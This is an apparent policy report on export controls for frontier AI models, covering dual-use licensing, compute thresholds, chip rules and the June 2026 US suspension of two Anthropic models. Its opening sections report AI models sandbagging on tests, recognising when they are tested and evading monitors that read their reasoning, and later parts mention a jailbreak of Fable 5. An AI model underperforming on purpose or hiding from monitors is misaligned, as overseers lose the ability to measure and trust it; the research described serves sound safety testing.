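Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out a model's full ability. Testers may do it badly because they have too little time or computing power, poor software around the model, or a version that still refuses some requests. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a certain network, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, but a state that makes a hundred has more than a 99% chance of getting in at least once. The state can also keep improving its tools for a year, while the testers under the American framework may have only 30 days.

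A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the safety group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test after letting them read that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document made a high score desirable. The test was artificial, the skill was harmless, and the experiment does not show how often models sandbag without being given such a reason. But a model now two years old could already do it without special training.

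UK AISI has studied whether testers would notice a model underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which did this, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct examples was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, even with only one example. This sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

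A testing institute can use that remedy only if it is allowed to retrain the model. A developer might allow CAISI to do this but not a foreign institute, which would then be much less able to detect sandbagging. The foreign institute would also have to consider sandbagging by the developer itself. A developer that wanted permission to export could train a model to fail certain tests or supply a weaker version.

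Even a model that isn't hiding its abilities may behave differently in a test. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests from its training, because tests often have tidy scenarios and easy opportunities to misbehave that real work lacks.

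OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). This combination is a problem for testers, who often read a model's reasoning to find out whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

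These findings do not cast doubt on the model's perfect record on UK AISI's hardest practice network, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in by trying less hard. They matter more for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. If the newer model recognises such tests more often, its similar score is a little less reassuring.

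Developers can read the model's full reasoning and compare it with what the model did. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of that reasoning, so a foreign institute testing through an ordinary account would find it harder to tell whether the model was behaving well only because it was being tested.

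## How dual-use export licensing decides on a transfer

A developer that is satisfied with the tests may still need its own government's permission to send a model abroad. Governments have long required licences to export dual-use goods such as machine tools, encryption software and advanced chips. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the largest AI models to its list of controlled goods, but it never enforced that entry and removed it on 19 November 2026. The chips that run AI models are still on the list.

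### What a licensing officer asks

A licensing officer needs to know what the item is, where it is going, who will use it (the end user) and what for (the end use). For chips, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds how many the buyer wants. Quantity matters little for a model, because anyone with one copy of the weights can make more.

Suppose an American developer wants to install a model in the data centre of a foreign power regulator. A licensing officer first looks for the model on the control list, where each entry determines which destinations need a licence. The officer then considers whether the regulator's country is a close ally, under an arms embargo, or neither, and whether the regulator shares staff or computers with the army. The officer also considers whether checking a power grid for flaws is a believable reason for wanting this model, and whether the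 model might end up with somebody other than the named user, which is called diversion.

Officials judge each application under a published review policy, which sets their default decision. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a problem, and under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Between these two, they decide case by case. The US Commerce Department can change the review policy for an item while keeping the item on the control list, as it did for advanced chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Some exports qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter go ahead without applying if it meets set conditions.

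The President controls dual-use exports under a 2018 law, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system under the Export Administration Regulations. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review applications.

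In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 sets common rules, but each member state's authority decides on applications. That authority must consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion. The regulation does not list the recipient's need for the item as a factor. A government that believes it has a right to a technology is therefore more likely to have the export approved if it shows a credible civilian use than if it argues for that right.

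### List entries and catch-all controls

An export can need a licence because the item is on a list or because of what the exporter knows about the buyer.

The US Commerce Control List describes items in technical detail and gives each entry a code. The EU has a similar list in Annex I of its dual-use regulation. A list is predictable because an exporter can compare its product with the description before looking for customers. But officials have to foresee which technical features will matter, and they may take years to add a new technology.

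Catch-all controls cover some items that aren't on the control list. Under the American rules, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles, or for military intelligence in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so an exporter can't escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions. BIS also names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with some or all items. And it can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

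The EU's main catch-all control covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. Another covers unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. Sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export, so a French developer that sent weights to Brazil would be exporting them. Most transfers between member states need no licence.

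Catch-all controls work badly for a model with many legitimate uses. If a French developer sold an unlisted model to the army of a country under no arms embargo, the EU's military catch-all would not apply, even if the army planned to break into a neighbour's networks. France could add its own control, since the regulation lets member states do so to protect public security or human rights. Otherwise, the developer would decide whether the sale was safe.

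### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Many entries on the American and European lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which conventional weapons and dual-use items to control. It began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on the Soviet bloc (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Russia is a member and China is not.

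Wassenaar's members agree on the lists by consensus, and each member applies them through its own law. The founding document leaves every decision on a transfer to the member concerned. Members tell one another about certain refusals. If the United States refuses to sell a sensitive item to a country, Japan may still approve an essentially identical sale, though it should notify the others. A shared list entry for AI models would therefore make more exporters apply for licences, but it would not stop one member from supplying a government that another had refused.

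The need for consensus also makes the lists slow to change, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several members have since used their own laws to adopt similar controls on quantum computers and other new technologies, and they could do the same for model weights.

One Wassenaar entry comes close to addressing the concern about Mythos. Since 2013 the lists have covered software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. Security researchers complained that the wording would hinder ordinary defensive work, and in 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. A licensing officer would have trouble applying the entry to a general-purpose model that can write a working attack. Such a model is not obviously "specially designed" for that purpose, because its developer also trained it to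 write letters and summarise reports.

### Entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the United States created an export control entry specifically for AI models. This entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mostly concerned chips. It covered the weights of closed models, meaning models with unpublished weights. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

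AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of the rule's text. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and eighteen allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Recipients based in these nineteen countries could use a licence exception if they kept the weights out of arms-embargoed countries and in a sufficiently secure facility.

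The security conditions required the facility to store the weights on machines that no other organisation used, vet its staff, and limit how fast data could leave. If someone could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the facility had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A one-terabyte file would take six months to copy at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is far slower than a home internet connection.

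Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list. Greece, where ENISA has its headquarters, was not among them, so a request to send ENISA the weights would apparently have met a presumption of denial, while a German ministry could have received them without a licence. However, the rule controlled transfers of the weights themselves, and ENISA's later access to Mythos 5 did not require it to hold them. The rule expressly allowed approved data centres to offer customers access to models through an interface.

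The entry left out published models, because American export rules generally don't cover published software and technology. BIS also did not want to restrict a closed model that was no better than one anyone could download. BIS therefore exempted closed weights trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, which made the effective threshold the larger of that number and 10<sup>26</sup>. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it, the threshold could "float upwards" as published models improved.

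This was a sensible attempt to account for the baseline, but *P* would have been hard to calculate. Developers could work it out themselves or ask BIS to classify their model.

According to National Law Review, a model that a company built by further training an open model became controlled only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 25% of the operations used for the most advanced open model.

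### Two hypothetical models

Researchers often estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. In this invented example, two closed models each have one trillion parameters:

- Model A trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer concentrates on software security, and the model becomes very good at breaking into networks.
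- Model B trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its developer concentrates on translation and office work, and the model is poor at hacking.

If the best open model is well behind both, so that *P* is below 10<sup>26</sup>, the entry treats them like this:

| Who receives the weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A German ministry with a secure facility | Not covered | Licence exception |
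| ENISA in Athens | Not covered | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A Chinese ministry | Not covered, though a catch-all control may apply | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The control-list entry covers the translation model but not Model A, the one that can hack. Officials could still use a catch-all control to stop Model A from going to a Chinese intelligence agency, but only if they learned of the sale or the developer recognised the end use and applied for a licence.

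Now suppose a company publishes a better model, and training one as capable takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *P* rises above Model B's total, so the entry no longer covers Model B, even though Model B hasn't changed. Exempting Model B is reasonable if the published model is at least as good at everything that matters. But the comparison was based on an average of widely used benchmarks, so a closed model with one unusual and dangerous ability could have become exempt because an open model did better on general tests.

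### Why training compute is an imperfect sign of danger

More training compute usually produces a more capable model, and a developer can calculate the total without first settling what counts as dangerous. The developer can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. These advantages help explain why the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and why an American reporting rule, since revoked, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

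*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the objections to such thresholds. The main one is that users can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing power when they run it, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more computing power when run. This hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be far below the threshold.

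Computing power also affects tests that might replace a threshold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that differences between frontier models often become clearer when testers allow more computing power.

Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, developers could match today's 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> model with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three years. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so they could add a dangerous specialty to a permitted model without noticeably changing the model's total compute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a narrow system trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in its field despite poor general scores.

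*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that most thresholds determine what a developer must do as its models become more capable, but little about who may have them. This also limits their use when several governments want the same model. Entry 4E091 was unusual in linking a threshold to the recipient's location, but it sorted recipients mainly by country. Poland was not on the list, so a hospital authority there faced a presumption of denial, while a British intelligence agency could use the exception.

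### How the entry ended and what control of weights remains

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements, the Trump administration's Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce them. Commerce announced this in a press release, which can't repeal a regulation, so the rule was still legally in effect, as GAO noted a year later. GAO also said that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce used an "is informed" letter to restrict Anthropic's models.

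Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new BIS rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The firm identifies two surviving parts, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and a provision that extends American controls to certain foreign-made chips anywhere in the world.

The American list now appears to have no entry that controls a model's weights based on the computing power used to train it. A developer could apparently send closed weights to an Indian ministry as freely as to a German one, unless another control applied.

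Several existing rules might still require a licence to transfer model weights. The catch-all controls cover unlisted technology, so a developer that knew a foreign laboratory wanted the weights for a weapons programme would need a licence. A specialised model might also fall under an existing entry, for example if its weights amounted to technology for making a listed missile part. The 2018 law also lets Commerce impose new requirements, including on a single company, and Woodward and Rogoyski stress that dropping the Diffusion Rule left this authority intact.

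This is less predictable for a developer than a list. Under 4E091, a developer could have looked up a country and learned roughly what to expect. Now it may find no license requirement and then receive a letter that imposes one.

### What the November 2026 rule controls instead

The new rule rarely uses the term "artificial intelligence" because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced it with "super intelligence", or SI, in US government documents. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is what most people call an AI chip. The new name doesn't mean that the chip, or the model running on it, is more intelligent than a human.

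The rule mainly targets remote computing, which allowed Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips to rent time on them in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS had taken a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server, as long as they could not download it or receive its code. McQue (2026) describes how the rule closes this loophole in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, and mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese firms.

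The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for chips that an exporter knows will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count too. Officials review these applications case by case.

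"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on how fast a chip calculates and the length of the numbers it handles. In 2025 the White House estimated that 26.9 million units equalled roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new threshold is about 760 such chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a large customer's work across several buildings.

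The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may face export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next, are exempt.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. The rule also gives the government more oversight of some foreign chip designers that use factories in other countries.

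The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Export licensing is a technical process, but the White House and other departments can rewrite the policy that licensing officers apply. The rule's details may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

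The rule's effect on a government depends on how it gets access to a frontier model. A Brazilian ministry that used a model on the developer's American servers would not need to import any chips. If it wanted to run the model in its own building, it might not need a licence for the weights, but it would need one for new advanced chips. It would probably find it easier to rent computing power in Brazil from an American company, whose chips qualify for the exemption. The rule could therefore push the ministry towards depending on an American supplier, which it may have wanted to avoid.

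### Whether to control chips or models

Model weights are easier to move than chips, which are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should concentrate on hardware because openly released weights resemble encryption more than they resemble uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

The history of encryption supports this. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the software, and industry lobbied against the restrictions. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The comparison is weaker for a model like Mythos, whose weights are a secret file rather than a published method.

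Chip controls also limit what a state can do with a model it already has. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies such a state could run. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a state that obtained the weights might already have enough for a serious cyber operation.

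Open models are the first argument against relying on chip controls. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that American controls limit the hardware available to Chinese developers but don't stop their finished models from spreading worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, took over the practice network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

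On the 41 exploit tasks CAISI used, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty. Chip controls did not prevent a Chinese company from building a model that can sometimes carry out a whole attack. They may have helped keep it behind, but the comparison can't separate the effect of scarce chips from differences in data, methods and skill.

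Belfield notes that chip controls also need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which make essential equipment or the chips themselves. Officials then have to know what happens after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide this into checking where the chips are, who is using them and for what. The November rule makes the second and third checks more important, because someone in Beijing can use a chip that stays in an approved building in Singapore.

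Both kinds of control may encourage states to build their own technology. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, though a close ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same reaction to AI controls, because allies can never fully trust a promise not to cut them off.

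Chip controls are better suited to slowing a rival's own AI development than to deciding which governments should have a particular model. An officer who approves 500 chips for a ministry learns little about whether it will run a translation system or Mythos on them. A control on weights lets officials decide who receives a particular model, but it works only if nobody has published or stolen the weights. 4E091 would also have needed a better measure of danger than training compute. Commerce now controls chips through published rules and can still restrict a particular model by letter.

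## The US suspension of foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department became the first authority to use export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Its order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days and applied equally to all non-Americans, including Canadian software developers, British government testers and Chinese intelligence officers.

### From release to return

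On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Mythos 5 was released in April, but Anthropic announced an earlier model, Mythos Preview, that month. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

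At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

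The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

Even a passport check at login would have missed many users. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, points out that companies build models into their own tools and that automated agents also send requests. If an American hospital's scheduling software had relied on Fable 5, a Filipino nurse on a work visa who asked it a question might have received an unlicensed export, and Anthropic would have seen only the hospital's account.

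Anthropic and the government then held talks almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A second letter from Lutnick on 26 June, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. All the approved organisations were American. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

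The model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This was probably because officials could more easily approve access for a short list of known organisations than for the general public.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. The law firm Steptoe describes promises of this kind as conditions of Fable's return. Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

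Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect customers' nationality. If it collects this information, it could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans. That would make such an order easier for a future administration to issue, and foreign customers would be more exposed to losing access.

### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, so its licence requirement took effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are private and often precede a public rule, according to Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. He considers the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

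Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- 15 CFR 744.22, an export regulation, lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 export-control law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

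Neither fits well. The regulation is about particular countries, while the order covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person on those grounds.

The statute requires public notice and consultation between departments before officials identify an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They wanted a reply by 26 June, but the department does not appear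 to have published one.

### Whether an answer from a model is an export

An "is informed" letter can add a licence requirement only to something that is already an export, so the order's legality depends on whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs, and any access to the running model.

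The weights are the easiest to call an export, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers, so an analyst in Athens who uses Mythos 5 never gets a copy. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the files. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warns that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

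Access to a model is harder to classify as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable involves no such release, because the user sends text and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

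The department has long held that remote computing is not an export, which supports this argument, and Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on that view. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests the House thought the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

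The government could argue that access to a model reveals more than access to ordinary software, because a user can distil the model, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release. It compares them to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

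This reply is good on the text of the rule, but it may understate how much distillers can gain. Even so, distillers need thousands of requests, and the order also covered someone who wanted to ask one question.

Harvard Law Review describes another possible defence for Anthropic, an exemption for software that has already spread widely, but it is less convincing. Only a few partners had access to Mythos 5. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but if using a model doesn't reveal it to the user, having more users doesn't make it published.

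The government has more legal support for the theory about outputs. American export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a foreigner asks for technical details of such an item and the model supplies them, controlled information may have crossed the border, regardless of where the weights are. Rozenshtein suggests this could cover help with equipment and software for cyberattacks.

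Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel made the fullest case for this view before the order, in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They argue that a missile schematic is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model produced it. They cite the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model gave information about at least one category of military equipment that was likely to be controlled, though nobody built the equipment to check the answers.

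Khawam and Schnabel regard the developer as the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. The developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Export rules exempt published information, but Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model can combine scattered public facts into information that nobody has published.

Their theory justifies controls on some answers, but it does not easily justify an order against a whole model, since most answers contain no controlled technology. The order covered even an official asking Fable 5 to summarise a report, who would receive nothing that the rules describe. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but identified no outputs and no controlled item that they would help someone make. Again, answers that the model has not yet written look like potential access.

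The best argument for the order is that a broad ban was the only safe way to prevent the narrower set of illegal exports. Neither the government nor Anthropic can read every answer in advance, and a request that appears to come from Singapore may come from a reseller working for Chinese intelligence. If the safeguards fail, nobody can take back the information released. Loveless (2026) presents this as the conservative course in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, with officials stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

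Rozenshtein accepts that the legal framework is plausible on its face, but thinks a total ban could be justified only as a precaution against inadequate safeguards. The two sides disputed whether the safeguards were inadequate. The precautionary argument is also stronger for a ban of a few days than for one of several weeks, and much stronger for Fable 5, whose users were largely anonymous members of the public, than for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen.

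Other laws would not have avoided these difficulties. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, so they can apply to a service even when there is no "release". But the law that authorizes those sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The department was more legally cautious in its November rule on remote computing. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement applies to transfers of the chips themselves, so the department did not need to show that using a computer remotely is an export. The department left the question about models open.

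### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the 2018 law, and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order, and The Next Web reports that it also planned to seek an injunction.

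The government lifted the order a week later. As of early December, no ruling or dismissal appears to have been reported. A judge could find the case moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could reply that the department might do the same thing again, and the fact that Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements would support that argument.

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the export order in court. That got its models back quickly, but it means no court is known to have decided whether the department can issue such an order. A developer that receives another such letter would face the same penalties and legal uncertainty.

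### Whether the order was justified

In the letter, Lutnick stated the government's concern that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but he gave no evidence for that risk. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. He also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

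Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws were minor and already known. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this kind, no frontier developer could release anything new. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

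The later retest, in which weaker models found the same flaws, supports Anthropic's account of the jailbreak. Officials did not have the full results on 12 June, so a short pause while they checked would have been easier to defend than the order they issued.

The government may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. If the report were true, the order would look more reasonable, and the public argument over the jailbreak would have addressed only part of the government's reasons.

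Hoefer also identifies a disagreement that no retest could settle. One approach is to control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic argued on this basis. The other is to control any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models exist. A government might prefer the second approach because it is much easier to administer and because governments can't recall an ability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials would need another way to choose which ones to control.

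Critics suspected that the choice was political. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if such limits were lawful and necessary, they should also apply to other companies' models with similar abilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic, although they made a request to OpenAI before its launch and gave Anthropic an order after its launch.

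### What allied governments and foreign defenders lost

The EU lost its offer of Mythos access within days, and Britain failed to get an exemption. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. That is probably too strong for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, because they kept it and Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher on cyber benchmarks. Agencies without the preview lost more, although ENISA had not yet begun work with either model.

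The order also shut out foreign testers, including UK AISI, which had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The US government was worried about jailbreaks, but its order excluded one of the teams best placed to find new ones. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis, without making the United States better prepared for one.

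The eighteen days explain only part of ENISA's wait, which lasted until September. After the department lifted the order, Anthropic was still consulting the government about foreign partners for Mythos 5, and nobody had published a deadline or criteria for those decisions. An allied agency could therefore still lack access to the model after the export control ended.

The longer-lasting damage may be to trust. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, concludes that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that American policy has left the country's AI industry on a shaky foundation. No one seems to have shown that an attack succeeded because a defender lost Mythos 5. Even without such proof, foreign ministries have reason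 to look for a second supplier, because they saw a working service disappear in an evening.

### Why nationality was the wrong way to choose between governments

Export officials usually distinguish between countries. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. The June order dropped that distinction, so ENISA faced the same restriction as the military-intelligence services that Lutnick was worried about. The order may even have been less effective against those services than against ENISA, because they can recruit an American or use an American company's account.

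The order was so disruptive because Anthropic couldn't identify the nationality of millions of individual users. Government customers are much easier to identify. Anthropic knew that ENISA was an EU agency and could have named it in a licence application. Lutnick's letter allowed such applications, so the department could in principle have approved one government and refused another. The department is not publicly known to have decided any application from a foreign government's supplier during those eighteen days.

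The second letter was closer to what a decision about governments needs, because it approved a list of named organisations. For people at those organisations, access now depended more on their employer than on their nationality. A Canadian analyst could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at Canada's own cybersecurity agency. Approving organisations makes sense, since officials can investigate an organisation's work and security more easily than those of every person who uses a model. But the list included no foreign organisations, and a government that wanted to join it had no published standard to meet.

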